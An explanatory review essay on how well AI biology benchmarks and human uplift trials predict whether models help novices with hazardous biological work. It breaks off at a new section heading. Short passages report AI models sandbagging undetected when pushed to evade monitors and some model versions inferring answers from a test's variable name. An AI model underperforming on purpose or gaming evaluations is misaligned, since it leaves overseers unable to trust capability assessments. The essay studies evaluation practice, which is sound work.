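# Do AI Benchmarks Predict Real-World Uplift on Hazardous Tasks? Validity, and the Limits on Laboratory and Free-Generation Studies

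## What uplift means and how it is measured

AI developers test their models for knowledge that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and much of that testing uses exam questions. By early 2025, models were doing very well on them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory troubleshooting, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, said it remained unclear whether a beginner could use such a model to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in summer 2025 in which beginners with AI were no more likely than those without it to complete the core tasks in a real laboratory. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026)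 traces part of that result to mistakes that newer models no longer make. The trial result is compatible with the exam score, which measures how well a model answers questions and not how much it helps a beginner in the laboratory.

### A comparison between two groups

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than similar people do without it. Measuring it requires a comparison group, because a beginner who succeeds with a chatbot might have succeeded anyway with a search engine and instructional videos. Researchers therefore split participants at random into two groups and give AI to only one. The other group, called the Internet-only arm, may search the web but not use AI models. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in schooling, talent and patience, so researchers can attribute a large enough gap in results to the AI.

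*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the word "uplift" presumes improvement, although the effect of a treatment can be positive, zero or negative. A model that gives confident bad advice could leave a beginner worse off than a search engine would. The paper also found that organizations use the term differently. The think tank RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI safety institute reserves the word for help with harmful real-world tasks. OpenAI seldom uses it, and has used it to mean a change in performance from one version of a model to the next, with no human participants.

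Participants in the Internet-only arm may still get help from AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines now have AI built in, that some of the web is AI-written, and that participants can use a commercial chatbot at home after hours. Any of these would improve that arm's results and so shrink the measured uplift.

Choosing a baseline is a deeper difficulty. Some developers compare a new model with the tools available in a fixed year, others with whatever is publicly available now. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives arguments for and against a fixed year. A moving baseline could hide danger, because each model might look only slightly more helpful than the resources around it while the absolute level of help kept rising. But a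 fixed year may become too rigid as the surrounding risks change. A trial run today can only approximate a fixed-year comparison, because researchers cannot give a participant in 2026 the internet of 2021.

### Two ways to state the result

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1% of the Internet-only group and 4% of the AI group complete a task. The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it, here 4. "Risk" in this statistical term means the chance of an outcome, not danger. The difference between the rates is 3 percentage points. Accurate reports of this result could sound alarming (AI quadrupled a beginner's chance of success) or minor (the failure rate fell from 99% to 96%).

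Whether the difference or the ratio matters more depends on the question. If 1,000 people attempted the task, 40 would succeed with AI instead of 10. The 30 extra successes are the number of attempts multiplied by the difference in success rates, which is 3 percentage points. That gain is not obviously small if a single success could be catastrophic. The ratio is useful when the number of attempts is unknown, because it shows that AI would multiply the total number of successes by four.

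The ratio is also unstable when success is rare. Suppose each arm has 100 people, and four succeed with AI and one with the Internet only. One more success in the Internet-only arm would cut the ratio from 4 to 2, but the difference would fall only from 3 percentage points to 2. If nobody in the Internet-only arm succeeds, the ratio is undefined. On an easy task, the ratio can be small even when the gain is large. If half of the Internet-only arm succeeds, the ratio cannot exceed 2, even if everyone with AI succeeds, which is a gain of 50 points.

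Researchers have not settled on one measure of uplift. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gives its headline result as a ratio, reporting that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate on written and computer-based biology problems than novices with only the Internet. METR describes a worrying result that a future trial might find as a difference of 15 percentage points. Readers can't convert one measure into the other without the Internet-only group's success rate, so a report of uplift is of little use unless it gives the rates for both groups.

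Some researchers would not try to measure uplift as a number at all. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes an attempt to run volunteers through a test protocol, after which the team concluded that seeking statistical power (the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists) "does not make sense for uplift studies". They would rather describe in detail how AI changes what people do, because they think regulators and designers don't currently face a go/no-go decision that needs one unambiguous answer. The case for detailed description is good, since Rodriguez and colleagues could find the models' mistakes only because the trial had kept transcripts and notebooks. The claim about decisions is harder to accept, because some developers have committed to making go/no-go decisions.

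### Knowledge, performance and risk

Separate evidence is needed to show that a model has extensive knowledge of virology, that it makes amateurs capable, and that it puts the world in more danger. People often infer the second claim from the first and the third from the second.

Exam scores are evidence of the model's knowledge. For instance, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) presents the Virology Capabilities Test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out a misuse project from start to finish.

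A person using a model can achieve much less than the model can do alone. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices who were using models, which suggests that the novices weren't getting the most out of them. People could also do better than a model's test score implies, because they can question several models for hours, compare the answers and ask follow-up questions. A test that allows one attempt per question doesn't measure any of this. Laboratory work also requires manual skill.

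The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, helps convene a working group of evaluators from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The group's overview, NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), covers tests of models, tests of safeguards and uplift studies, and states that "None of these evaluations directly measure biological risk." To infer a change in risk, an analyst has to specify who the attacker is, where they work and how harm would follow, and then find evidence that AI removes or weakens a bottleneck on that path or makes the harm worse. A model that scores higher on biology questions may change very little if the attacker cannot get materials or laboratory space, but a model that can troubleshoot experiments may change a lot if the attacker has both and is stuck because experiments keep failing.

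Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google first assesses what a model could contribute to harm without safeguards, then separately assesses the risk that remains once safeguards are working. The second assessment can consider other public models, because Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if equally capable models are available with few safeguards. The same measured uplift could therefore correspond to quite different levels of risk, depending on who can access the model and what else they could use.

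### Kinds of evidence, from cheap to realistic

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* sorts the evidence into four tiers. SecureBio builds biology tests for AI models, so it has a stake in how people rate those tests, but it is frank about their faults in the post.

The lowest tier of evidence is theoretical argument. People point to the obstacles that past bioweapon attempts faced, interview experts, or run forecasting exercises. This work costs little, and it persuaded enough security-minded people to get the field started and funded. It does not persuade people who doubt that a model's skill in, say, programming will carry over to biology.

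The next kind of evaluation tests the model by itself. Many of these evaluations are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that give comparable scores across models. In others, experts question the model at length, or the model works in a simulated research environment. SecureBio estimates that developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, though METR puts the cost of LAB-Bench, a well-known biology benchmark, at $2.9 million. Running an existing benchmark on a new model costs a fraction of that, which helps explain why developers rely on them. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that benchmarks made up around 40% of the biological risk evaluations in Anthropic's published model reports, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. SecureBio compares evaluations to test-tube studies in drug development, which are better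 than reasoning about mechanisms but can't replace a clinical trial.

The third tier is the real-world uplift study, in which people work in a wet lab, where they handle biological or chemical materials. SecureBio estimates that a study large enough to be informative costs millions of dollars, and it counts only one so far, the trial by Hong and colleagues. It considers small studies hardly better than anecdotes. Even a large study can mislead if the task is too hard or the trial too short, because readers may conclude that there is no effect when the study could not have detected one.

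Actual incidents and near-misses would be the most conclusive evidence of uplift, though SecureBio hopes never to have it. Even this evidence might not be enough, because investigators would still have to show that the attacker could not have managed without AI.

SecureBio's four tiers leave out studies in which participants do written tasks. Zhang and colleagues had people answer biology questions and solve computer-based problems, some with AI and some without, and none of the tasks involved lab work. This is an uplift study because it compares people with and without AI, and a taxonomy from the Frontier Model Forum includes controlled studies both on a computer and in a wet lab. Such a study belongs between SecureBio's second and third tiers. It measures whether people can get useful answers out of a model, which no benchmark does, but not whether they can then carry out the work. A reader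 commenting on SecureBio's post proposed adding a tier at about the same level, partly because it would be cheaper to repeat for each new generation of models.

SecureBio's longer-term hope is to find "correlates of uplift", cheap test results that track what trials with people find.

### Novices and experts

Uplift depends on who is being helped. NTI's *Risky Business* describes the worry that one OpenAI product could teach beginners to make or use dangerous biological materials, and the worry that it could make such work easier for experts. Both worries recur throughout the field.

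In these studies, a novice is a participant with little or no laboratory experience, but participants' backgrounds vary. Zhang and colleagues included people with backgrounds in English and philosophy alongside science and engineering students who could program. Half of the participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues came from biological fields, although most had done very little laboratory work. The two groups presumably started with different knowledge, so a result for one may not hold for the other.

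Most of the measured evidence concerns novices, partly for practical reasons. METR notes that expert teams are harder to recruit and that success at novel research is harder to define than success at an established procedure. But SecureBio guesses that the first people to misuse AI in this way will be those who could almost have done it already and got a little extra help, rather than complete beginners. If that is right, the best-studied group is not the most worrying one, and even strong evidence that novices gain nothing would leave open how much AI helps more capable people.

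### Why developers and governments need the answer

The large AI companies publish safety frameworks in which they name capabilities that would oblige them to add protections. The Frontier Model Forum found that these frameworks had converged on much the same threshold for biology: whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other resources. This is a claim about uplift. The wording differed between companies in May 2025, when the Forum compiled it:

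| Company | Who gets the help | How much help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A non-expert | "Material uplift" | Other public research or tools |
| Anthropic | People with basic science or engineering backgrounds | "Significantly assist" | Online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | A "low-resourced actor" | "Significantly assist" | Not given in the threshold |
| Microsoft ("High" level) | An expert facing a novel threat, or a medium-skilled person facing a known one | "Meaningful uplift" | Not given in the threshold |
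| OpenAI ("High" level) | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Tools available in 2021 |

These phrases help determine which safeguards a developer applies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires strong safeguards against misuse before a model that reaches the High level is released to outside users. The higher Critical level includes, among other things, models that enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat. If a model reached that level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had worked out adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for models that significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, and a higher one for models that could replace the world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.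 At the lower threshold, Anthropic promises security controls and automated filters on the model's use, among other measures. At the higher one, it extends protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses.

None of the companies in the table puts a number on "significant" or "meaningful", and the Forum concedes that developers have to use their own judgment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, notes that OpenAI's threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. If it meant 0.01%, or one novice in 10,000, a trial would need about 10,000 novices using AI before its organizers could expect one success.

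METR explains that when models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks, a company could point to the low scores as a reason to think that the risk was low. Models now beat experts on most of those benchmarks, so companies can no longer make that argument, but the high scores don't establish that the risk is high. OpenAI faced this difficulty when it launched an agent that could work with a user's own data and carry out tasks. It said in its *ChatGPT agent* report that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the High safeguards as a precaution.

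Governments are also commissioning tests. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the European Commission's AI Office had chosen it to develop biological threat evaluations in support of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. It will do this as part of a consortium that will monitor whether AI is widening access to biological weapons. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had already given SecureBio a contract for similar work.

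## The steps from a test score to a claim about real-world risk

Suppose a model outscores most virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and someone concludes that it will help amateurs make a biological weapon. That conclusion needs at least five premises:

1. The score reflects what the model can really do.
2. The test covers the things that actually stop people.
3. A user can get the model to apply its ability to the user's own problem.
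4. The user can carry out what the model advises.
5. The tested task resembles the one an attacker would face.

There is now good evidence that high scores reflect real ability. The evidence for the other premises is much weaker.

### What is in the tests

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Virologists with PhDs, or close to getting them, wrote the questions and reviewed each other's work. Each question describes a laboratory situation in detail, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements about it. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Flipping a coin for each statement would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question about one time in 1,000. The questions concern methods that could be used for harm as well as good, but SecureBio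 left out overtly hazardous material. The 36 expert virologists who took the test, answering questions in their own specialties with access to the internet, averaged 22.1%.

LAB-Bench, which the research organization FutureHouse released in 2024, is broader. Its multiple-choice questions cover the work of a biology research assistant, such as finding facts in papers, reading figures, searching databases and manipulating genetic sequences. One part, ProtocolQA, tests troubleshooting. The question writers put a mistake into a published laboratory protocol and described the bad result, and the model has to choose the fix. OpenAI rewrote 108 of these questions to require a short written answer, which is harder than choosing one. It gave them to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience, and the 80th-percentile scientist scored 54%.

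By 2026, models were scoring close to the maximum on several parts of LAB-Bench. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor with more than 1,900 tasks, most of them not multiple choice. Its 125 troubleshooting questions use longer protocols, some of them unpublished. The model sometimes has to find the mistake in a full document, and it is allowed to name only one, because models otherwise tend to suggest several changes. Accuracy was 26 to 46 percentage points lower than on LAB-Bench, depending on the model and the type of task. The paper compares models' scores on the two tests but does not compare models with human experts.

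OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports Astra's September results on four tests of whether a model could help a novice. Two are the virology test and the short-answer version of ProtocolQA, and OpenAI helped build the other two. One of these has 60 multiple-choice questions on troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that is hard to put in writing. For the other, TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote out procedures they had personally used and then introduced realistic mistakes.

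| Test | Expert score that OpenAI uses as a threshold | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, short answers | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The threshold for the tacit-knowledge test is the score a test-taker would get by giving the experts' most common answers. The other thresholds are roughly the 80th-percentile expert's score.

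Scores on the virology test have risen slowly this year. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% when SecureBio tested it in April, higher than any of the human experts. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for the next model, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 57.8% in SecureBio's own run. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological capability.

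### Whether the score reflects real ability

A score can be too high if the test's answers leaked into the model's training data, because the model may then recall answers it could not have worked out. SecureBio recommends keeping some questions private and adding marker strings to published ones, so that leaks are easier to detect. The test itself can also contain clues. OpenAI used to ask models which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without telling them that exactly one would. Some interim versions of its models worked this out from a variable name in the test software that included "single_true".

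But leakage doesn't explain the high biology scores in general. The procedures in TroubleshootingBench are not online, and Astra still beat the 80th-percentile expert.

Other faults make scores too low. Testers may use poor prompts, withhold tools such as web search, or skip training the model further on biology, and so get less out of it than a determined user would. These failures of elicitation (drawing out a model's best performance) are why OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound. Refusals also lower scores. Astra refused so many of the tacit-knowledge questions that its score was 63% or 90% depending on how OpenAI counted them. OpenAI counts a refusal as a correct answer to get a cautious upper estimate. SecureBio drops refused questions and scores the rest, which can be misleading if the model answers only a few, unrepresentative questions. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 outscored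 GPT-5.5 on one pathogen test even though it refused more than 90% of the questions. Testing a version of the model without refusal training avoids this problem, and OpenAI does so for its higher, Critical threshold.

A model could also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that Astra could do this without its monitors noticing, but OpenAI had pushed the model to evade them, so the finding doesn't show that Astra sandbags unprompted. Developers also have a motive to lower scores, since a low score can spare them costly safeguards. SecureBio warns that a company could suppress a model's performance on a dangerous-capability test while the capability kept growing.

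Outsiders often can't check for these faults. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports against the STREAM reporting standard. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 criteria for any one evaluation, even counting partial credit, and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23.

These problems matter more for low scores than for high ones. If a model does well on questions it cannot have seen, poor elicitation or sandbagging would only mean that it is even more capable than it looks.

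### Whether the test covers what stops people

A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures what people take it to measure. It has predictive validity to the degree that its scores predict a later outcome outside the test. A written driving exam may be an excellent measure of whether someone knows the rules of the road but a poor predictor of who will crash.

Experts can judge a biology test's construct validity partly by reading the questions. Predictive validity is harder to establish, because researchers would need to compare how people perform in the laboratory with several models that have different test scores. The large trial by Hong and colleagues provides one such result, for models from mid-2025, but a single result is not enough to fit a trend. The relationship also may not be smooth. SecureBio points out that use of programming agents rose suddenly once they became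 good enough for real work, although their benchmark scores had been climbing predictably. Nobody knows where a similar threshold lies in biology, or whether models have already passed it.

Epoch AI compared the most common tests in mid-2025 and judged the Virology Capabilities Test substantially more informative about real-world risk than LAB-Bench or WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The virology questions test practical know-how that would matter to someone producing a pathogen, whereas the WMDP questions often resemble a science quiz. Epoch AI also objected that the mistakes planted in ProtocolQA's protocols may not resemble the ones people really make, and that an attacker could look up the correct published protocol.

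If Epoch AI is right, Astra's failure to reach the ProtocolQA threshold, the only one it missed, is not very reassuring. OpenAI's short-answer version makes guessing harder, but it still uses mistakes planted in published protocols. Astra passed TroubleshootingBench, which addresses both of Epoch AI's complaints better because its procedures are private and its mistakes include errors of execution.

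Working virologists average 22.1% on the virology test, on questions in their own specialties, so people evidently don't need a high score to do the work. They presumably get by through trying things, repeating experiments and asking colleagues. A model that scores two and a half times the expert average therefore isn't necessarily two and a half times as useful as an expert. But a beginner working alone has no colleagues to ask, and a model that knows more than any single virologist might be a good substitute for those colleagues.

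OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, raises another problem. Benchmarks built around images that scientists selected for publication may miss the failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations that fill everyday laboratory work.

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, object more broadly that finding information is an early stage of a biological attack. The attacker must still produce the material, test it and release it, and each stage requires skills and resources that a chatbot may not supply. They reviewed the four studies then available on whether language models helped people plan an attack. One had no comparison with ordinary internet access, and none of the other three clearly found a statistically significant gain. They concluded that the evidence did not support the popular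 concern about AI and biological risk, and called for analysis of the whole chain. They knew of no experiment connecting better access to information with success at the later stages.

The empirical part of this critique is now weak. The studies tested models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are far less capable than today's, and a small study that finds no significant effect doesn't show that there is none. The point about the chain is much stronger, because a test made entirely of troubleshooting questions can't show whether troubleshooting is what stops people.

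### Whether people can use what the model knows

Novices using models often do worse than the models alone, perhaps partly because of how researchers write test questions. In the virology test, an expert has already noticed that something went wrong, decided which details matter and described them in the right terms. A beginner has to do all of that before the model can help, and may not notice the problem until much later.

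A long conversation might make up for the beginner's difficulty, but Cai (2025) notes in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that the virology test measures only single exchanges. Only studies with people can show whether the difficulty or the conversation matters more.

Skeptics say that even if a beginner gets good advice, the real obstacle is physical skill, which people acquire through practice and which no written test measures. Epoch AI thinks this objection has some force but that skeptics probably overstate it, because expert virologists don't seem to rank manual skill far above the other obstacles. Much tacit knowledge is also judgment, such as knowing which result looks wrong, and a model can put some of that into words.

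Skeptics also point out that an attacker needs a laboratory, which is expensive to equip and hard to acquire without attracting attention. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. Epoch AI replies that many people already have access to suitable facilities. Even 30,000 is a lot of people if one of them could do catastrophic harm, so the estimate is better evidence that most novices will fail than that AI adds no risk.

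Some newer tests cover more of the practical work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one that measures how much of a laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out by itself, using harmless organisms. If machines could do the handling, a user's lack of manual skill would matter less. But the workflow is simulated, so the test can't measure how well the model responds when real equipment fails or real samples behave unexpectedly.

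### Whether the tested task resembles the real one

Test builders avoid the most dangerous subject matter because a test that closely matched an attack would be hazardous to publish, and keeping it private would prevent outside scientists from checking it. So most tests use a safer task as a stand-in. OpenAI says that two of its new tests of biological design are less directly relevant to threats than the problems they stand in for.

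A model might do well on a stand-in for a hazardous task and badly on the task itself. Evidence from SecureBio suggests that GPT-5.5's knowledge, at least, doesn't get worse as the subject gets more dangerous. SecureBio built a companion to the virology test about pathogens that a panel of experts considered especially worrying. GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% on the companion test in April. It outscored every human expert who took that test, as it did on the original.

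Tests can reproduce the subject matter of a real attack more easily than its circumstances. As Epoch AI explains, even a laboratory trial may overstate AI's help if the task is too easy or if the organizers provide equipment that an attacker would struggle to obtain. It may also understate that help, because a real attacker might persist for years and have far more at stake than the participants.

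### Why a low score can reassure and a high score cannot alarm

If a person needs certain knowledge to succeed, a model that plainly lacks it cannot supply it. A low score can therefore rule out a danger without evidence about what the user could do next. Epoch AI calls a high score highly ambiguous, and it can't establish that the danger exists because the user may still fail for other reasons.

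A low test score can be much stronger evidence that a model is safe than a high score is that it is dangerous. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that a new model would give novices dangerous help. A model that would do so scores high on the test 99% of the time, but 80% of harmless models also score high, because knowing biology isn't enough to make a model dangerous. A high score then raises the chance that the model is dangerous only from 20% to 24%, while a low score reduces it to about 1%.

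The low score is this informative only if the testers got the model's best performance. Suppose weak elicitation or sandbagging causes 15% of dangerous models to score low, instead of 1%. A low score then reduces the chance that the model is dangerous only from 20% to 16%. SecureBio adds that mistakenly clearing a dangerous model does far more harm than mistakenly flagging a harmless one, so even a small error rate matters.

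For several years developers could use low scores in this way. Then the tests saturated. Models scored so high that the tests no longer distinguished between them or gave any reassurance. On most of the public multiple-choice biology benchmarks that Epoch AI examined, models were below human experts in early 2023 and clearly above them by mid-2025. A test can stop being useful well before scores reach 100%. OpenAI is considering retiring TroubleshootingBench, on which Astra scored 48%, because it may be approaching saturation. As a precaution, OpenAI treats Astra as High, as it did ChatGPT agent, but allows that further laboratory studies might change that conclusion.

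A harder test doesn't automatically restore the reassurance that older tests once gave. LABBench2 leaves models plenty of room to fail, but failure is reassuring only if a person would need a model that could pass. A novice may not need help at the level of the 80th-percentile scientist, so a model that falls short of that level on a very hard test could still help the novice past an obstacle. Harder tests are good for tracking progress, and SecureBio notes that researchers can keep a continuous record if they run a few models on both the old and new tests.

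Low scores can still rule out more extreme dangers, such as novel threats, to some extent. Astra fell short on all four of OpenAI's current tests of biological design, and OpenAI concluded that the model had not reached the Critical level. That conclusion depends a good deal on judgment, because OpenAI set the pass marks after internal discussion and, for three of the tests, a survey of 14 outside experts. Anthropic likewise decided in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model did not cross the company's threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Developers may not be able to rely on low scores for these dangers for much longer either.

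### A worked example with five steps

A simple model shows how much the untested steps matter. The modeled task has five steps, two that mainly require knowledge and three that mainly require manual skill. Without AI, a novice has a 60% chance of completing each step and gets one attempt. The chance of finishing the task is 0.6⁵, or 7.8%.

If an AI model raises the novice's chance of success on each of the two knowledge steps to 95% and does nothing for the others, the chance of finishing becomes 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 19.5%. The risk ratio is 2.5, and the difference is almost 12 percentage points. Further progress on the knowledge steps would then add very little, because even a model that made success on them certain would raise the chance of finishing only to 21.6%.

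Suppose instead that each hands-on step has only a 20% chance of success. Then 0.3% of novices finish without AI and 0.7% finish with it. The ratio is still 2.5 (before rounding) because the hands-on steps reduce both rates by the same factor, but the difference shrinks to less than half a percentage point. In a trial with 100 people in each group, the most likely outcome is that nobody in either group finishes.

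| Success rate on each hands-on step | Finish without AI | Finish with AI | Risk ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.8% | 19.5% | 2.5 | 11.7 points |
| 20% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2.5 | 0.4 points |

Peppin and colleagues are right that difficult later stages keep the overall chance of success low. But in this model, those stages don't reduce the factor by which AI multiplies that chance, so someone could accept everything Peppin and colleagues say about the chain and still be concerned.

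OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) uses similar reasoning. Errors compound across the steps of an experiment, so one step with a low success rate can hold back a whole project. OpenAI therefore expects a marked change in capability only when success rates at the individual steps are fairly high.

Multiplying the rates assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that someone who has completed the early steps is no more or less likely than anyone else to complete the later ones. This assumption is doubtful for several reasons.

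People differ in ability. As an extreme case, suppose that 60% of novices can do all five steps and 40% can do none. Each step still has a 60% success rate, but 60% of people finish, rather than the 7.8% we get by multiplying the five rates. AI that helped only with the knowledge steps would make no difference, because everyone who failed those steps would also fail the hands-on ones. Real groups fall between this case and one where success on each step is independent, so multiplying the rates probably understates how many people finish and could overstate the ratio of finishers with AI to finishers without it.

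A small early error that nobody notices can also ruin a later step that the novice performs perfectly. If AI catches such errors early, it improves the results of later steps that it seemed to have no part in.

People can also retry failed steps, and this time and persistence can replace some of the help they would otherwise get from AI. If the novice in the original example gets a second attempt at each step, and it is as likely to work as the first, the chance of finishing is 42% without AI and 59% with it. The ratio drops from 2.5 to 1.4, although the difference grows to 17 percentage points.

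Finally, knowledge and hands-on steps are not fully separate, because good advice about why an experiment failed might improve the next attempt at the bench. In the harder version of the example, raising the chance of success at each hands-on step from 20% to 30% would multiply the chance of finishing by 3.4, which is more than the gain from nearly perfecting both knowledge steps with AI. How much models help people with hands-on steps is the most important number in the calculation, and a written test of the model alone can't measure it.

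## What people achieve with AI on written tasks

In some uplift studies, participants answer biology questions or write plans, some with AI and some without, and nobody enters a laboratory.

### Novices answering specialists' questions

Zhang and colleagues at SecureBio and the data company Scale AI tested 57 novices on eight sets of tasks. Over two months, ten of them, most with backgrounds such as English, film or psychology, worked through six sets of questions, including the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench. These ten alternated between working with and without AI, which should reduce the effect of differences in ability between people. The other 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, took the two sets of long computer-based tasks. Each of them typically did one task, either with AI or without it.

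Participants in the AI arm could use several leading models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and compare their answers. They had up to 90 minutes for a virology question and up to 13 hours for the longest task, a multi-part virology design problem.

The headline figure of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio and is easy to misread. It means that AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, by 4.16. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, a risk ratio of about 3.5 and a difference of about 12 percentage points. That is a large gain, but novices with AI still got most of the answers wrong.

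The gains varied by task. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the average score was 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it. On SecureBio's companion test about human pathogens, the scores were 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it. The largest gap was on a programming task, where the score rose from 16.7% to 77.8%.

Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of the task sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them, including both virology tests. The experts did better on a molecular biology test, scoring 32.5% against the novices' 25.3%. The comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI. But extra time can't fully explain the novices' results, because novices without AI also had up to 90 minutes per virology question and scored far below the experts.

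AI made no clear difference on the 13-hour design problem. Participants averaged 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without it, a gap that was not statistically significant. The organizers had given everyone the published paper that documented the method, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this left participants to read the right source without having to find it. If they are right, some of AI's help on the other tasks may have been in finding sources, which matters less to someone who already knows where to look. But this was only one task with about 15 participants, and the organizers accidentally left a required part out of the instructions.

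The study's main weakness is its sample. Ten people produced all the results on the six question sets, and most questions had only two attempts. Some participants had experience testing language models, which a typical novice would not have. On the other hand, most of those who did the written questions were staff paid hourly with no bonus for correct answers, so they may have tried less hard than someone with a strong motive.

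The participants used ordinary models with safeguards, and 89.6% of those with AI didn't indicate any difficulty getting past them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safeguards hardly hindered anyone, which is a strong conclusion to draw from people not mentioning a problem. A language model sorted the participants' comments into categories, and it recorded a refusal by an AI model for 22% of the Internet-only participants, who weren't supposed to be using AI.

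### The gap between a model and its user

On several of the tests, the models alone scored much higher than novices who used them, so a novice would have done better by copying a good model's answer.

| Test | Novices with AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% on average |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 10.7% on average, 21.1% for the best model |

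Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, is the exception. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that a long exchange between person and model is especially valuable on open-ended problems. They may be right, but only one person attempted each of its 18 questions, and the team stopped collecting data early because a few participants had found test questions posted in full online. The models also answered without worked examples in their prompts. Better elicitation would probably have raised their scores and widened the gap on the other tests.

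Part of the gap seems to come from novices trusting their own judgment when the model's answer was better. Most participants with AI (83%) tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. People who know little virology have a poor basis for rejecting answers from a model that performs well in it, even though checking answers is normally good practice. Participants were also overconfident. Those who said they were 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time with AI and about 35% without it.

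A much larger study of a harmless subject found a wider gap. For *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,298 members of the British public and gave them medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to say what might be wrong and choose what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever source they would normally use, such as a search engine.

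When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people without them. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time on average, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time. Transcripts showed that people often left out important details. Models also suggested correct conditions that people then omitted from their answers. Neither the models' scores on medical exams nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how badly real users would do.

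AI helped the novices in the biology study but not the public in the medical study. The models and tasks were different, but how the problem reached the model probably mattered too. The biology questions were already in precise technical language, and 80.5% of the participants with AI asked the models directly for answers to key questions. The medical participants had to act as patients and decide what to mention. A beginner whose experiment has failed would also have to decide what to tell the model, so the biology study may overstate how much of a model's knowledge a novice could use in a laboratory.

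### Early studies of attack planning

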